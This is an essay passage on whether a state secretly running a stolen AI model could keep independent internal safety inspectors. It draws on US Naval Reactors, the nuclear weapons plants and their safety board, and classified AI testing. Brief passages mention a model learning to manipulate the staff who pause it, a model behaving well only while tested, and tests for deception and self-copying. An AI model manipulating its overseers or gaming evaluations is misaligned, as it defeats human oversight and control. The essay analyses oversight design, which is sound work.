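Inspectors would probably still find problems at a secret operator that has a stake in safety, as they did at Californian firms. Those employers had almost ideal conditions for self-interest to work. Injuries were frequent and visible, and employers regularly saw what they cost, yet an inspection still led to improvements that apparently paid for themselves. A secret operator gets much less feedback of this kind. But a firm with 34 employees may have no safety specialist, whereas a state that feared losing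 control of a model could hire dozens. The state would overlook fewer obvious faults, so an inspector would be useful mainly for finding the faults that all its specialists miss, as outside testers were at Anthropic.

The lesson from Gujarat about dependence applies almost unchanged. The director of a secret programme might hire a contractor to test the stolen model and decide each year whether to renew the contract. The contractor would soon learn which results were welcome, and because the programme was secret, no engineers from the local college could repeat the measurements. A rule barring the director from choosing or paying the testers might do more to get the state honest reports than finding more honest testers.

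## Whether a secret programme can supply its own independent check

A state can keep its theft of a model secret and still stop the programme's director from choosing his own testers. It can set up an internal independent check, a body whose members know the secret but work outside the operator's chain of command, and who can inspect and stop the work. This is the best fallback for the argument that self-interest can replace outside scrutiny. A ruler who fears an accident, and suspects that officials will put avoiding blame first, has good reason to pay for such inspectors. The United States has tried something like it twice in its secret nuclear industry, with very different results.

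### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy powers its submarines and aircraft carriers with reactors whose designs are secret. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, according to *Environmental Liabilities* by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The director writes and enforces the safety rules. When Admiral Hyman Rickover retired in 1982 after more than thirty years in charge, President Reagan set out the director's powers in an executive order and fixed the term at eight years. Most officers change jobs every two or three years, so a director usually outlasts any commander who resents his decisions.

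The captain who wants to sail therefore doesn't set the rules for the reactor. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, and his successors have done the same. New operators spend about six months in a classroom and another six at a training reactor before joining a ship. Examiners from outside the ship come aboard roughly once a year to run drills, and a crew that does badly can lose permission to operate. Captains also write directly to the director about reactor problems, which makes it harder for the officers in between to soften bad news.

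After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigators held up Naval Reactors as an example for NASA. They liked that its managers had to look for objections when nobody on the staff raised any. The programme had also taught the lessons of the Challenger accident to more than 5,000 of its people. NASA was already comparing its practices with the Navy's in an exchange described in NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003).

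The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. If the yearly chance of an accident were above about 1 in 2,300 per reactor, a record that long without an accident would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either, though the Thresher's reactor probably shut down as the submarine flooded in 1963, leaving it without the power to surface.

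The Soviet navy offers a rough comparison. Its crews also lived a few metres from their reactors, so they had the same personal stake in safety. In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant at sea and had no backup cooling system. Eight of the men who improvised one died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 a reactor on another submarine exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten people. The crews' stake can't explain why the two navies fared so differently. But Soviet designers were also more rushed, so the American system of inspection can't explain the whole difference either.

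### What auditors found

Much of the published evidence on Naval Reactors comes from its own staff. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026) wrote the programme's account of worker safety in 2025, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, and the programme's director approved it. Outside auditors have occasionally reviewed the programme. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) reported that the programme's laboratories met every federal and state standard for radioactive releases, and that records showed no one had exceeded the annual exposure limit. GAO (1991), which had often testified about problems elsewhere in the Energy Department, told Congress it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program".

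A later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016), found nothing to suggest that the safety procedures were inadequate. In 2011 the programme had compared its own rules with the department's nuclear safety rule, which does not apply to it, and found several major differences. Five years later it had dealt with two of them but had not fully considered others, including one about a single process for handling safety questions that employees raise.

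An employee had pressed the programme on these matters in May 2015. Managers discussed them with the employee several times and drew up a plan, but then put it off until 2017 because of "higher Program priorities". The employee resigned in July and complained to the inspector general in August, which led to the audit. Allegations had also prompted the 1991 review, and in 1980 two former instructors at a training reactor in Connecticut made 17 allegations, including leaking valves and exposure to asbestos, which GAO (1980) investigated. The Navy's internal check has therefore never been the only one, since people who distrusted it could go to auditors who did not work for the director.

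The check has also missed misconduct for years. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for about seven years before a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

### The weapons plants

The factories that made American nuclear warheads had no comparable check. The Energy Department and its predecessors both owned and regulated them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded the plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm.

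Some of this harm was deliberate. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington state released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living downwind found out only in 1986. Other harm affected the operator too. In 1957 plutonium caught fire at the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. The government had strong reasons of its own to prevent a second fire, but plutonium burned there again in 1969, doing tens of millions of dollars of damage.

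News of accidents also failed to reach senior officials. In 1988 congressional committees published a memo in which an engineer at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina had listed 30 serious reactor incidents since 1957. The contractor, Du Pont, said it had reported them to the government's local office, but officials in Washington said they had not known about them.

The government has also been slow to accept the cost of the illnesses. ProPublica's *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* reports that Hanford workers filed 102 new compensation claims over about three and a half years, and that the Energy Department did not recommend approving any. Washington state approved 75% of them anyway, and the department appealed against all but seven of the approvals. A state can evidently leave its own employees to bear part of an accident's cost, which reduces the self-interest that is supposed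 to make it careful.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had led lawmakers to doubt that the Department of Energy could keep its own plants safe. The board has a staff of about 110 and five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its inspectors work full-time at five of the ten sites it covers. By law, the department must give the board prompt and unfettered access. The board can't issue rules, fine anyone or stop work, but it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must answer in writing.

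Advice of this kind has led to some changes. In 1990 the board asked for a thorough readiness review before Rocky Flats resumed plutonium work, and a recommendation in 1995 led the department to adopt a common system for managing safety at all its sites. In 2019 the board warned that the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble warheads, lacked adequate safeguards against some accidents. The board closed its recommendation on Pantex in January 2025, according to the Department of Energy (2026). More recently, the board noticed that designers of a new plutonium plant had assumed that workers would see or smell a leak in time to escape.

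The department can also be slow to act on the board's advice. It agreed to 17 steps in response to a 2020 recommendation on its safety rules, and was still delaying some of them in 2025. Outside reviewers also found in 2018 that the board's members were so divided that staff had lost confidence in them.

### How the board lost its access

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board declined quickly, although Congress never repealed its powers. In July 2025 the board told Congress that the Department of Energy had not denied it any information in the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). By then only two of its five seats were filled, and by that October it had one member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The board needs three members to issue formal recommendations, so a president who does not want its advice can prevent them by leaving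 seats empty.

Then the department began to refuse the board access. The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organisation, describes a memo of March 2026 in which two senior officials ordered field staff to withhold certain information and to "disregard" any directives from the board. Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reports eight explicit refusals in the first half of the year. Because of these refusals, the board could not review the electrical testers that protect warheads at Pantex from stray current. The board later stopped posting its inspectors' routine reports while it and the department reviewed their sensitivity, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

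The department can point out that it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in the financial year that ended in September 2025, but it did so before the refusals. It is also trying to produce more warheads, and pressure to do that put production ahead of safety during the Cold War.

On 28 October 2026, highly radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed handling box at Savannah River. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* summarises the board's one-page report. Workers had done the same task before with small amounts, but this time they used "orders of magnitude greater quantities". The extinguisher failed to put out the fire, which burned for 45 minutes, and security rules delayed some of the emergency crew because their badges lacked the right markings. Tests found no contamination. The report does not link the fire to the board's loss of access, and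 accidents also happened when the board had good access.

The public knows about the refusals because the law makes the board report them to Congress every six months. If a ruler let the inspectors of a stolen model weaken in the same way, nobody outside would hear of it.

### What an internal check needs

An internal check has to be independent of the people who want to use the technology. The director of Naval Reactors is only partly independent. He doesn't command the fleet, but he builds the reactors he regulates, so he might hesitate to condemn his own design. An inspector's independence also depends on who picks him, as the audits in Gujarat showed. At Hanford, local groups used to choose their own representatives on a citizens' advisory board. Cary reports in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the White House will now choose the members.

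The check also needs the power to stop work. The weapons board has lasted without that power because it could publish its findings, and the department had to answer to Congress and the press. A secret programme has no such audience. If its inspectors can only advise, the director can ignore them without consequence unless the ruler happens to read their reports.

Inspectors need expertise of their own, or they have to take the operator's word for what is dangerous. They also need staff who can report problems safely, because even the Navy's annual examinations did not catch the cheating.

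Nobody has a tested design for such a check in AI, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, offers a published list, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety. She imagines that the American government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work. Four of her seven proposed features deal with internal checks:

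- Staff could file a dissent through a stand-in who hides their identity, and a panel from outside their chain of command would settle the matter.
- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and a board would have the last word.
- That board would consist of technical experts. The project would need its approval, by more than a simple majority, before using a new model internally or giving it access to more systems.
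- One team would audit the project's safety work, and a separate team would do nothing but estimate the risk.

The other three concern rival states, ways of verifying treaties and the use of AI to speed up research.

Some of her details suit AI particularly well. For instance, the person who carries out an order to pause should have no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. She also warns that an employee could use the power to halt training for sabotage, so she suggests that a cautious project might let staff request a pause but not order one, although this would slow the response.

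Her list overlaps closely with what the nuclear cases suggest, but this is not independent confirmation, because she borrowed some of it from the weapons board and the civilian nuclear regulator. She wants her board to have the binding authority that the weapons board lacks. But that authority would come from an act of Congress, and some of her auditors would issue public reports after officials removed the secrets. The project she describes does its work in secret, but its existence is public.

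### When few people may know

Each inspector a state lets into the programme could reveal the theft, so the state will want as few as possible. Three inspectors who depend on the same ministry for their careers and eat lunch with the engineers may not stay independent for long. The programme would also be too small for a stand-in to hide who had dissented.

Secrecy can keep safety knowledge even from people inside a programme. During the Second World War, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that was enriching uranium for the atomic bomb. He found workers storing large quantities of uranium solution without knowing that this could start a chain reaction. The army had told them very little about the material. The laboratory at Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger. As Feynman later told the story, he first had to warn the officers that Los Alamos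 could not take responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked, and the officers agreed within minutes to let him tell them.

In the story, Segrè and Feynman could serve as an internal check because they knew the secret and did not work for the plant. But the check also depended on one laboratory having the experts and the standing to insist, and on somebody thinking to visit. A secret AI programme could copy the arrangement by letting engineers from another agency inspect its computers for faults every few months. The engineers would not need to be told where the model came from, though anyone skilled enough to test a frontier model would probably guess.

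### Finding cleared experts

Governments already test AI models in secret, and a little of this work is public. In October 2024 President Biden ordered the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with hacking and nuclear weapons. That year Anthropic disclosed that specialists from the department's nuclear weapons agency were testing a Claude model in a top-secret setting to see whether it revealed dangerous nuclear knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic and the agency announced a filter that separated harmless nuclear questions from worrying ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

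These tests show that a government can examine a model thoroughly without publishing the details. But they cover a subject in which the government employs most of the experts, as the NSA did with codes in the 1970s. Specialists in warhead design can tell whether an answer would help a bomb-maker, but they have no special skill at recognising a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Most experts on that problem work for companies, universities and small non-profits, and many would fail a security check or refuse to take one. The model tested was also publicly known, and its developer wanted it examined.

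The Pentagon's director of operational testing is the nearest thing to an inspector for the military's own AI. Congress created the post in 1983 so that the services would no longer be the only judges of the weapons they buy. A major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported on it to Congress, in a classified version if necessary. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual for testing weapons that use AI. Five months later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the director's staff by about half. The office has some of the power that the weapons board lacks, but it also depends on leaders who want its findings.

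### China's safety bodies

China now has organisations that might supply experts for an internal check, though their public work has a different purpose. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, alongside an international summit in Paris. The association is a network of existing universities and laboratories with strong government support, and it calls itself China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In July 2025, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai published a report on tests of many models for dangerous abilities, including deception and self-copying.

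Testing public models well does not give these bodies authority over an intelligence agency. An association that represents China abroad would also be poorly suited to keeping such a secret, because its experts meet foreign colleagues and publish papers.

The state could instead recruit experts directly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some employees of DeepSeek have reportedly had to hand in their passports because they know things that may count as state secrets. A government with this much control over its AI companies could quickly bring their best engineers into a secret programme, meeting the condition that many other states would find hardest. But an inspector who can't leave the country without the government's permission may be unwilling to tell it that a prized project has to stop.

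China's Communist Party also has a discipline commission that can investigate officials in almost any ministry. It could punish an official who hid an accident, if it heard about it. But its inspectors specialise in corruption and disloyalty, and would need engineers to tell them whether a model was safe.

### Inspectors who serve the same state

Even a well-designed internal check serves the state's interests. In the worked example, an official who can shift most of the blame skips the tests. An inspector with the power to stop work could insist on as much testing as the state would want, which would cut the risk from 20% to 7.2% if the tests could find every failure. That is still ten times the level that would be best if harm to foreigners were also counted. An inspector who insisted on another three months of testing to protect foreigners would be working against his own government's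 interest, and his superiors could reasonably tell him that this was not his job.

A state can have reasons to care about foreigners' safety, as the United States does with its nuclear-powered ships. They call at ports around the world, and host governments can turn them away, so the United States has promised to follow the same reactor safety rules there as at home. Japan, where an American nuclear-powered carrier is based, could make trouble if the Navy broke that promise. Governments can bargain like this because they know the ships carry reactors, whereas a stolen model is hidden from the countries it might harm.
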